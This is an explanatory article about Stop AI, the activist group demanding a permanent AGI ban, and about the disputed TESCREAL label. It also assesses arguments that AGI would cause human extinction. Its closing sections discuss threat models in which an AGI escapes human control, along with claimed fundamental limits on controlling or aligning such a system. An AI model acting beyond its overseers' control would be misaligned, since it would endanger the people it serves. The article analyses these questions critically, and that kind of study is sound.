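# Stop AI and activism against AI extinction risk that rejects the TESCREAL ideologies

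## Stop AI, doomers and the TESCREAL label

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. Its members believe that the companies racing to build this technology are likely to cause human extinction. Police have arrested several members for protests such as blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

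Many warnings of this kind come from the research field of AI safety, which gets much of its money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Stop AI is on bad terms with both. One of its best-known supporters, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, goes further and blames a family of futurist ideologies for the AI race. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named that family TESCREAL. An "anti-TESCREAL doomer" would be somebody who fears extinction by AI and rejects those ideologies. Stop AI's own documents contain much stronger evidence that it fears extinction than that it rejects the ideologies.

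### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's charter, which Stop AI (2025) quoted in a press release, defines it slightly differently, as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence, or ASI, is a system far more capable than people in almost every field. The two terms can overlap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill in the US Congress, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which others would call AGI. The distinction matters little to Stop AI, whose *Proposal* says that an AGI able to do AI research could improve its own design and quickly become a superintelligence. The group asks for a ban that starts below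 AGI, at any model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Extinction risk here means the chance that every human being dies because of AI. People often use "existential risk" or "x-risk" as a synonym, but the meaning is slightly different. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2002, and interprets it as covering any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans. On that reading, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe even though nobody would die of it. Torres opposes Bostrom, and this is not a neutral paraphrase. Still, a person can dread extinction without caring whether posthumans ever settle the galaxy. In a Stop AI notice for a press conference, Kirchner spoke of the murder of people he loved and of everyone else on earth.

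A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well end humanity. Some people accept the label, but it usually implies criticism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and persistent critic of warnings about AI extinction, uses it as an accusation against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to launch AI safety as a field, and against researchers and campaigners such as Dan Hendrycks and Connor Leahy. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Sharon Goldman (2026) quotes her warning that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot uses "AI doomer scenario" to describe a story rather than a person, and considers the warnings more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

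None of these uses of "doomer" distinguishes people who never want superintelligence from people who want it later, once it can be made safe, so the word needs a qualifier. Yudkowsky, for example, is as pessimistic as anyone about the present AI race, but Torres quotes him as hoping for a "glorious transhumanist future".

### TESCREAL and Émile Torres

The letters of the acronym stand for seven schools of thought:

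- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, with indefinitely long lives and new senses among the hoped-for results.
- Extropianism: a libertarian and fiercely pro-technology movement that established transhumanism in Californian tech culture.
- Singularitarianism: machine intelligence will overtake ours at a moment called the Singularity, and people should help to bring that moment about.
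- Cosmism: in its nineteenth-century form, a vision of colonising space and resurrecting the dead; in its modern form, transhumanism with further ambitions added.
- Rationalism: in this context, a mostly online community devoted to better reasoning, in which Yudkowsky's writings have been central.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to find where their money and work do the most good.
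- Longtermism: improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

Torres described extropianism and cosmism in roughly these terms in a 2025 Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. Ozy Brennan expands the acronym in the same way in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. The dispute is over whether the seven ideologies belong together. Gebru and Torres argue that they form one bundle, with roots in eugenics, that drives the race to AGI, while Brennan doubts that the label is very informative.

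The word spread before its inventors published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) recounts that by June 2023 the *Financial Times* and other outlets had used or investigated it, and the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. In September 2026 Torres wrote on X that TESCREAL "is just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview", and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts that worldview. This is much broader than the original meaning, which covered seven named ideologies, and it makes it much easier to attribute opposition to TESCREAL to a person or group.

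Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, once held the views they now criticise. They were born in 1982, grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and later became an atheist. They spent about the first decade of their career as a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, and published two books on global catastrophe, in 2016 and 2017. By Torres's own account, the institute pushed them out and removed their writing from its website after they turned to ideas such as a moratorium on AI development. They later earned a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover and in 2023 published *Human Extinction*, a history of the science and ethics of the subject.

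On 19 October 2026, Torres announced in *Humor and Dread* (2026) that they were "cofounding an anti-TESCREAL institute". The plan was at an early stage. Torres was in talks with about 15 unnamed academics and activists and had a small amount of launch money. The institute might also publish Torres's book on the TESCREAL movement, which Bloomsbury cannot release before spring 2028. Torres also wrote of a "fledgling anti-TESCREAL movement", so at least one person plainly claims the first half of the label.

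### Stop AI's founders and members

According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Kirchner and Reichstadter had met through PauseAI, a network that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but the two men wanted to practise civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman that she "kicked them out".

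Reichstadter had already been a street protester for years. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the office of the Miami-Dade County mayor, and later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade. He told Farahn Morgan (2026), who profiled the group, that he first thought about the danger of very powerful AI in college, and that it became concrete to him when ChatGPT launched in 2022. Stop AI is usually said to have two founders, but its July 2025 press release listed Derek Allen as a third.

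Remmelt Ellen was another early organiser. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ellen called Kirchner and Reichstadter "my co-organisers" and explained their plan to block OpenAI's gate until a court held them in custody. Ellen put the long-term risk of extinction from AGI above 99%, but thought it made no sense to suggest that AGI might arrive within a year. The post openly corrected the group's press release on this point. By February 2026 Morgan was describing Ellen as an adviser to Stop AI.

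Neither of the two better-known founders is still in the leadership. The group expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly assaulted a colleague, and he has been missing since. Accounts of Reichstadter's status conflict. According to Morgan, he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Goldman reports a post on X in which Stop AI said it had removed both men in 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026) still described him as "currently affiliated". The group's own statement should carry more weight on formal membership, but Reichstadter spoke at the press conference Gazetteer SF was covering, so the break was evidently not total.

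In autumn 2025, members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, who also handles press relations. Wynd Kaufmyn, a former professor and labour organiser at City College of San Francisco, sits on the leadership council and has become the group's most visible member through her trial over a blockade.

Stop AI remains a very small organisation, based in Oakland, across the bay from the companies it protests against. About 20 members stood with Kaufmyn at her press conference before the trial, which Gazetteer SF was the only newsroom to attend. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* gives the same figure for the crowd after the verdict, and calls the group "loosely organized". According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), a separate campaign with a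 confusingly similar name, Stop the AI Race, organised the July 2026 march of about 400 people past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That campaign asks companies only to commit to a pause if their rivals do the same.

### Whose label is it?

"Anti-TESCREAL doomer" is an outsider's label for Stop AI. The group uses neither "TESCREAL" nor "doomer" in the text of its *Proposal*, where it calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization". It takes no position on any of the seven ideologies in the *Proposal* or in its July 2025 press release. Stop AI cites Bostrom, one of the thinkers Torres attacks most, for its definition of superintelligence. Ellen's post on the blockade, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not discuss TESCREAL either.

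The case for applying the label rests mainly on conduct. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. The group has also criticised Yudkowsky on social media. Transformer reports that Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photograph of themself in a Stop AI T-shirt. Torres and the group clearly sympathise with each other. But Shah chairs the trust that helps govern Anthropic, one of the companies Stop AI wants to shut down, and people can be angry at those who work with AI companies without holding any view on transhumanism or the far future. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies politicians about extinction risk, has likewise attacked the main funder of AI safety work at length.

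Stop AI's beliefs about machines are better evidence. The group holds that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and rejects the argument that a superintelligence would be worth building to cure cancer or fix the climate. Those views are hard to reconcile with a future that belongs to digital posthumans, but a group can hold them without rejecting every TESCREAL ideology. Transhumanists disagree about AI, and some want an immediate halt to its development to avoid extinction, according to *Transhumanism and AI*, a survey of opinion in the movement. Opposition to replacing humanity is also common well beyond Torres's circle. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), who range from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, condemn the idea.

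Kaufmyn told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from "corporations running the world", and that her activism was about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist. She therefore opposes TESCREAL if the term just means the worldview of Silicon Valley. But if it means seven particular ideologies, her remarks show only that she dislikes the companies some of their adherents run.

The word "doomer" fits Stop AI better than the TESCREAL label does, although its organisers have grown wary of sounding like doomers. Under Hall, they began to talk more about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons alongside extinction. "We don't want the message to be all doom," Kaufmyn told Morgan. But Gazetteer SF's report on Kaufmyn's court sentence still describes the group's members as believing that AI will likely lead to human extinction.

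Torres, by contrast, rejects the ideologies without reservation, but it is much less clear how likely they think extinction is. In 2022 they published an essay in *The Washington Post* on how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. In their paper with Gebru, however, they stressed harm to marginalised people and the concentration of power. In September 2026 Torres argued chiefly about the aims of AI safety, which they called "broadly pro-extinctionist" because, on their account, its founders wanted a posthuman species to take over. One can support a ban on AGI for any of these reasons without predicting that it will kill everyone, so this evidence is not enough to call Torres a doomer.

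The table compares these positions with those of four others. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and championed modern cosmism, thinks the existential risk is low or nonexistent. PauseAI wants a halt until developers can proceed safely and under democratic control, and ControlAI campaigns by warning that superintelligence could kill every human on Earth. "Not shown" means the evidence above does not settle the matter.

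| Person or group | Expects extinction from AI? | Rejects the TESCREAL ideologies? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Yes, if companies build AGI | Not by name; hostile to effective altruists and to Yudkowsky |
| Remmelt Ellen | Yes, above 99% in the long run | Not shown |
| Émile Torres | Not shown; supports a campaign to ban AGI | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes, if anyone builds superintelligence soon | No; Torres names him as a leading TESCREAList |
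| Ben Goertzel | No | No; a leading transhumanist and cosmist |
| PauseAI | Treats it as a serious risk | Not shown; says most members consider themselves techno-optimists |
| ControlAI | Warns that it could happen | Not shown; criticises the main funder of AI safety |

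## The case against the TESCREAL ideologies

In their 2024 First Monday paper on TESCREAL, subtitled "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test one meant to do everything. They therefore ask why so many people in AI treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the values behind it come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

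The acronym began as a convenient shorthand for a list of ideologies. At the event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the ideologies in their draft overlapped so much that the list had become unmanageable.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists the paper's sources as writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative journalism about projects and money, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. Such sources can show who paid whom and what prominent people believed, but they provide much less evidence of what ordinary members believe.

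The argument combines four claims: that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics, that the same people and money sustain them, that they share a vision of a posthuman utopia, and that they drove the race to AGI. It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first started with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities, and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. Its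 supporters wanted individuals to choose enhancement for themselves, whereas the first wave had relied on governments.

The main link between the waves is the biologist Julian Huxley. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, Huxley popularised "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The organised transhumanist movement began in 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. One of the institute's members coined "singularitarian" in 1991, and Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

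This ancestry is well documented for transhumanism, but less so for the ideologies later in the acronym. Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2011 with global poverty as its first concern, and the paper connects it to the other ideologies mostly through its later turn towards the far future and through Bostrom's influence. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres dates the TESCREAL movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics.

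A view's origins cannot refute it. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, and statisticians have no reason to give those up. Modern transhumanists want people to choose enhancement freely, which matters because coercion was a large part of what made first-wave eugenics monstrous.

Gebru and Torres answer that the old attitudes survived along with the old ambition, and they rely on specific documents to show it. In 1996 messages that Torres later brought to light, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried that the press would call them neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than intelligent ones, in the same list as nuclear war. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric called PELTIV that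 scored people partly by IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points and that only an IQ above 120 could earn them.

The mailing list is ugly, but it was small and is now thirty years old. Bostrom's paper matters more, because the study of existential risk largely grew out of it. PELTIV is the most recent example and involved a central organisation of the movement, but scoring candidates by IQ is very different from ranking races, and the centre only tested the metric. Together, these documents support the claim that transhumanism and its close relatives carried over some eugenic attitudes. They give little reason to think that those attitudes explain what a typical effective altruist or AI safety researcher believes today.

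### Shared people and money

The paper is more convincing when it describes a network of people. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and helped found longtermism. Yudkowsky, also an active Extropian, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and the rationalist blog LessWrong in 2009. Goertzel belonged to Extropian circles, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for that book, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

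Money connects many of the same institutions. The table gives the larger sums in Globaia's account of the paper.

| Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, technology investor | Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than $1.6 million |
| Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others | OpenAI, at its founding in 2015 | $1 billion pledged |
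| Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX and Alameda Research | Anthropic | $500 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million |

These sums come to about $1.5 billion, two thirds of it in pledges. Jaiswal reports the paper as saying that the billionaires it names gave "tens of billions of dollars" to the bundle, which is far more than the listed payments. Some of the connections are also weaker than they look. Globaia files the grant to the Center for AI Safety under Musk's company xAI because the centre's director advises xAI. But the recipient was a non-profit, and a grant to an adviser's employer is not an investment in xAI.

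Still, there is clearly a network, though people disagree about how much can be inferred from it about its less central members. Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

In an FAQ, Torres denies having claimed that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList, and accepts that some effective altruists do not care about AGI or longtermism. Gebru and Torres's paper similarly says, in a sentence that Jaiswal quotes, that the ideologies drive the AGI race although "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews".

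That reply is fair as far as the paper goes, but it leaves open how many people hold the whole bundle of ideologies, which nobody seems to have measured. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius asked Torres whether many people really buy the whole philosophy, and planned to poll transhumanist veterans and readers of the magazine Mindplex on the question. Sirius is a longtime associate of transhumanism and was unsure how seriously its adherents took it. A poll of one magazine's readers would not settle the question, but it would be more relevant evidence than another list of founders.

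### The posthuman utopia

Gebru and Torres's third claim is that the same doctrine about AGI runs throughout the bundle, that it will bring paradise if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. The paradise is often meant literally. Pearce wrote of abolishing suffering and taking "paradise engineering" to the rest of the universe. Goertzel expected sentient AIs and uploaded minds to roam the stars and reshape spacetime. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans would merge with machines by 2045.

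Longtermism adds expected-value calculations. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If an action lowered the chance of losing that future by one part in 10⁴⁰, a change far too small to detect, it would add 10¹⁸ expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive now. On a strict reading of longtermism, that action would be worth more than saving everyone on earth. Similarly, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that, in evaluating actions, we could often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years.

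The quotations prove the claim for the people who wrote them, but they are weaker evidence about the heads of AI companies. Altman's promise of "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out", which the paper also uses, is grandiose, but a person could hope for cheap energy and better medicine without wanting to upload anyone. Many people would even share Kurzweil's hope that technology will eradicate illness if they thought it at all likely. Techno-optimism and posthumanism are different beliefs, and evidence that someone holds the first is much easier to find.

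Brennan draws a similar distinction but concedes that opponents in the AI debate share several assumptions. Yudkowsky thinks we should pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people whom AI could have saved will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine its course, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this with American politics, in which Republicans and Democrats fight over almost everything but take liberal democracy for granted. On this view, TESCREAL is a useful name for the assumptions behind a conversation, but it is a mistake to treat them as the creed of everyone who takes part.

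Brennan's analogy supports Gebru and Torres more than Brennan seems to intend. If two bitter opponents agree that humanity's descendants should fill the galaxy, anyone who rejects that goal can legitimately object to the whole debate. The objection does not apply to effective altruists who worry about AI but have no opinion about filling the galaxy.

Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion that promises heaven in this world. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of TESCREAL "millenarianism", the expectation of a coming paradise, itself echoes theological and ideological polemics of the early and middle twentieth century. The parallel may well be right,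 but it is an argument from ancestry, and it doesn't refute Torres any more than transhumanism's link to Galton refutes transhumanism.

A more serious dispute is over what the doctrine would justify. Torres asks what could be off limits to people who think the ends justify the means and that the end is paradise. Torres's examples include Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people, and Yudkowsky's argument that it is better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes.

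Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school use repugnant thought experiments to find where principles and intuitions conflict, and that philosophers in the bundle generally regard Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dictates what to do, as a paradox that needs a solution. People who work on AI risk don't need such arguments. They expect very powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, so the 8 billion people alive today give them reason enough to act. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts, chiefly how likely AI is to kill us.

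This convincingly explains what motivates most people who worry about AI, but it is less reassuring about what they might accept in return for safety. Brennan points out that Torres's targets have mostly raised funds, advised governments and cultivated journalists, like any other movement, and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. That is good evidence about the movement so far. But Torres worries about what people would be willing to do if they came to believe that paradise depended on it, and a record of ordinary lobbying is only partial evidence about that.

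### Why AI safety researchers count as TESCREALists

Torres puts Yudkowsky at the centre of the TESCREAL bundle rather than treating him as an ally, even though Yudkowsky fears AGI so much that he has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. Torres explains why most clearly in the newsletter post *AI Safety, Explained*.

According to Torres, early TESCREALists believed they needed genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which they included superintelligence) to become posthuman and settle the universe. They soon noticed that these technologies could also destroy the world, through malice or by accident. The obvious response was to ban them, as the computer scientist Bill Joy more or less proposed in *Wired* in 2000 when he called for moratoria on whole fields of research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky found a ban unacceptable because there could be no utopia without the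 technologies. The remaining option was to build superintelligence safely. The usual reason for building it first, given by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, is that whoever solves intelligence can then solve everything else. Torres thinks the field of AI safety exists to make that plan work.

On this account, those who build AGI and those who worry about it differ over timing and method. Andreessen wants AGI as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants to wait until somebody knows how to control it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described doom as the default outcome of a misaligned AGI but still maintained that people should build an aligned one.

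This history is plausible and fits Yudkowsky's career. He founded the Singularity Institute as a believer in the coming Singularity, which he once predicted for 2025. The history also suggests a fairly clear test, which is whether someone would accept a world that never builds superintelligence, even if everyone in it lived well. Joy apparently would have. Stop AI demands a permanent ban, so it would too. This puts the group outside AI safety as Torres describes it, whatever its members think about the other ideologies.

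Torres's next argument is much harder to defend. Torres reads existential risk as the loss of the posthuman utopia. If alignment is the problem of making sure that superintelligence causes no such loss, then an "aligned" AI is by definition one that brings about the TESCREAL utopia. Torres bases the charge of pro-extinctionism on this argument.

The conclusion follows only if AI safety researchers accept that reading, and many would not recognise it. Brennan explains existential risk as human extinction or a greatly curtailed future, such as a dystopia like that of *1984*, and the alignment problem as getting a powerful system to do what people want and being able to switch it off when it malfunctions. Someone can work on that problem without wanting digital descendants. Torres limits the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived". With that limit, it has some force against the field's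 founders, but it isn't evidence of what people who joined later hope for.

Torres does not always observe the restriction. In the same post, they attribute the wide publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 to an apparently coordinated effort among "TESCREAL folks". Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone. People can think such a warning deserves publicity without having any view about posthumans, and Stop AI gives the same warning.

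### Did these ideas start the race to AGI?

The causal claim is the most important of the four for Stop AI and its allies. If it is right, the people now warning about superintelligence helped bring it nearer.

Much of the early history supports this. Hassabis met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a singularitarian conference, and later secured his investment in DeepMind. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major donor to AI safety, were also early backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which influenced both Musk and Thiel, and Musk called AGI the "biggest existential threat". In 2015 Musk and Thiel joined Altman and others in pledging money to OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to build AGI for the benefit of all humanity. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, most of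 it from Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the effective altruist billionaire Dustin Moskovitz.

The people whom Gebru and Torres name played important parts in the history of all three companies, and fear of AGI was evidently part of their motivation. Musk's conduct fits the pattern especially well. He called AGI a mortal danger, helped start a company to build it, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, and founded xAI about three months later. The claim that AI safety helped start the race therefore seems right, though it was only one of the causes.

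It is much less clear that the ideologies were necessary, or that they keep the race going. The goal of human-level machine intelligence is older than they are. The researchers who proposed the first AI workshop in 1955 already wanted machines that could perform "the most advanced human thought activities", two years before Huxley's essay and more than thirty before the Extropy Institute. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper that cites Gebru and Torres among those who contest the motives behind AGI, traces the goal to the same proposal.

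Commercial motives also offer a simpler explanation for the past decade. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* recounts how interest in AGI revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI took up the term, first as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later as a central part of their marketing. The funding fits this account at least as well as the ideological one. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion the next year. That is more than six times the combined sums in the table above, and it came from a software company with an obvious commercial reason to spend it.

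The two explanations can both be true. Ideological donors may have funded a risky project when few ordinary investors would, after which ordinary investors took over. If so, the ideologies helped start the race but play a much smaller role in sustaining it, and a campaign that discredited longtermism would leave the commercial incentives unchanged.

Torres has recently used the acronym more broadly, which makes it harder to test the claim that TESCREAL drives Silicon Valley's AI race. The original claim was much more informative and more open to being proved wrong, but it becomes nearly a tautology if TESCREAL is simply the Silicon Valley worldview.

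### Objections to AGI that do not depend on the history

One of the paper's arguments does not depend on its historical claims. Gebru and Torres say that a system with no defined purpose has no defined safety test, and they cite Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and do much else. Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. The argument is best taken to mean that, although testers can measure a general system on many particular tasks, no collection of tests will cover everything people might do with it. That is true, and it becomes more worrying as the systems become more capable.

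Gebru and Torres's other examples are of harm that has already happened. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion images that developers used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. The head of technology at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although large models do poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres add that companies use talk of existential risk to escape blame for such harm. People can object to these harms without holding a view about eugenics, but the harms don't show that AGI would kill everyone.

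The paper ends by recommending that people build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" that put people's safety first. Torres has gone much further elsewhere, and Brennan criticises those positions most strongly. Torres has argued for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and has called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children reached the age of 15, compared with 96% today, and that premature babies and people on ventilators would die without the control of nature that Torres deplores. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the point, and may only want to avoid technologies with outsized risks. In that case, Brennan notes, Torres would agree with Bostrom, who originally developed that idea.

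These objections do not apply to the paper's narrower proposal, which allows medicine, solar panels and even a good deal of AI. Brennan's question about enforcement is harder to answer, and it applies to anyone who wants to outlaw AGI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticises Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build dangerous AI. Brennan cannot see how a moratorium would hold without some threat of force.

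## Stop AI's argument that AGI would cause human extinction

Whether a permanent ban is worth enforcing depends largely on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In the press release for its October 2024 blockade of OpenAI, Stop AI put the probability above 99%. It justified this estimate in one sentence, arguing that nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction.

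The conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can prove that a tossed coin will land heads, but this doesn't make tails 99% likely. Remmelt Ellen conceded in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the sentence was "a reasoning leap" and supplied the missing steps:

1. Nobody can test in advance whether AGI would be safe, because there is no AGI yet.
2. Nobody can prove it mathematically either. A proof would need an accurate model of how machinery that modifies itself would affect the world around it over time.
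3. Complex systems fail sooner or later. If AGI persists and takes over more and more of our work and surroundings, its failures will build up towards lethality at some unknown rate.
4. AGI cannot prevent all of these failures, because there are fundamental limits to control.
5. Its hardware needs conditions that are lethal to people, and selection will favour whichever machine parts happen to bring those conditions about.
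6. This will happen whatever the AGI wants, because selection among its parts will gradually override its goals.

Ellen treats steps 1 to 3 as an argument for precaution, and steps 4 to 6 as reasons to think that AGI would almost certainly kill us. People can support a ban because of the argument for precaution while thinking that 99% is far too high.

### The case for precaution

Ellen's earlier and longer post, *The Control Problem*, separates two claims. The weaker claim is that no method can establish that the long-term chance of AGI killing everyone is below some acceptable percentage. The stronger claim is that this chance rises towards certainty the longer AGI exists.

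There are good reasons to believe the weaker claim. Ellen points out that one direct way to test whether AGI is safe is to build it and check in each generation whether the people around us are dying. But if AGI turns out to be unsafe, nobody will be able to repeat the test.

Developers can learn something by testing less capable systems, but Gebru and Torres object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. Will Petillo, who has written several explanations of Ellen's view, adds in *Lenses of Control* that an AGI's own actions would keep changing the situations it faced.

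Still, demanding proof of permanent safety would be unreasonable. No technology could meet that standard, and neither could a decision never to build AGI, since nobody can prove that humanity will survive without it. Ellen's fallback, a guarantee that the long-term risk is below some small percentage, is much more sensible, although people will disagree about how small the percentage should be and how much the benefits of AGI should count. Humanity has survived for a very long time without AGI, which is better evidence of safety than anyone has for building it. So it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the builders, as Petillo also recommends.

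Stop AI relies heavily on this argument in its public material. On the event page for a protest at OpenAI, it wrote that experimental evidence of indefinite safety is impossible, and compared AGI to Homo sapiens, which has often driven less intelligent species extinct. The comparison is easy to understand, but it concerns what an AGI might want, whereas Ellen's stronger argument doesn't depend on that.

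### How much control is possible

Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system must sense its surroundings, model them, simulate the effects of its actions, compare the results with its goals and correct its errors. Every step is imperfect, since sensors pick up only a tiny part of what happens, models simplify, and the world can amplify small errors into large ones. An AGI would need such a loop to stay aligned with human values, so any general limit on control would also limit alignment.

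Ellen relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for those limits. He has collected dozens of impossibility results that might apply to AI, and wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. Haider also argues, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, that complete control of AGI is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can fully predict what the system does and that it meets every safety requirement.

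That is very likely true, but people rarely have complete control of anything, and they survive many failures. One of Ellen's critics on LessWrong mentioned Rice's theorem as a typical result of this kind of research. The theorem shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some specified way. Programmers can still verify particular programs, especially ones they designed to be easy to verify. The critic thought that the average item on Yampolskiy's list likewise had premises too strong to tell us much about AI.

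The lack of a proof that AGI can be controlled also does not prove that it cannot be. Yampolskiy himself writes in a journal paper that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that people once made such claims about flying machines and trips to the Moon.

Ellen accepts that control doesn't have to be perfect. The question in *The Control Problem* is whether more control is possible than is necessary. The fifth premise of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo's nine-step summary of the argument, is that a superintelligence would need more control to keep its original goals than any system can have. Petillo and several commenters agree that this premise is the crux.

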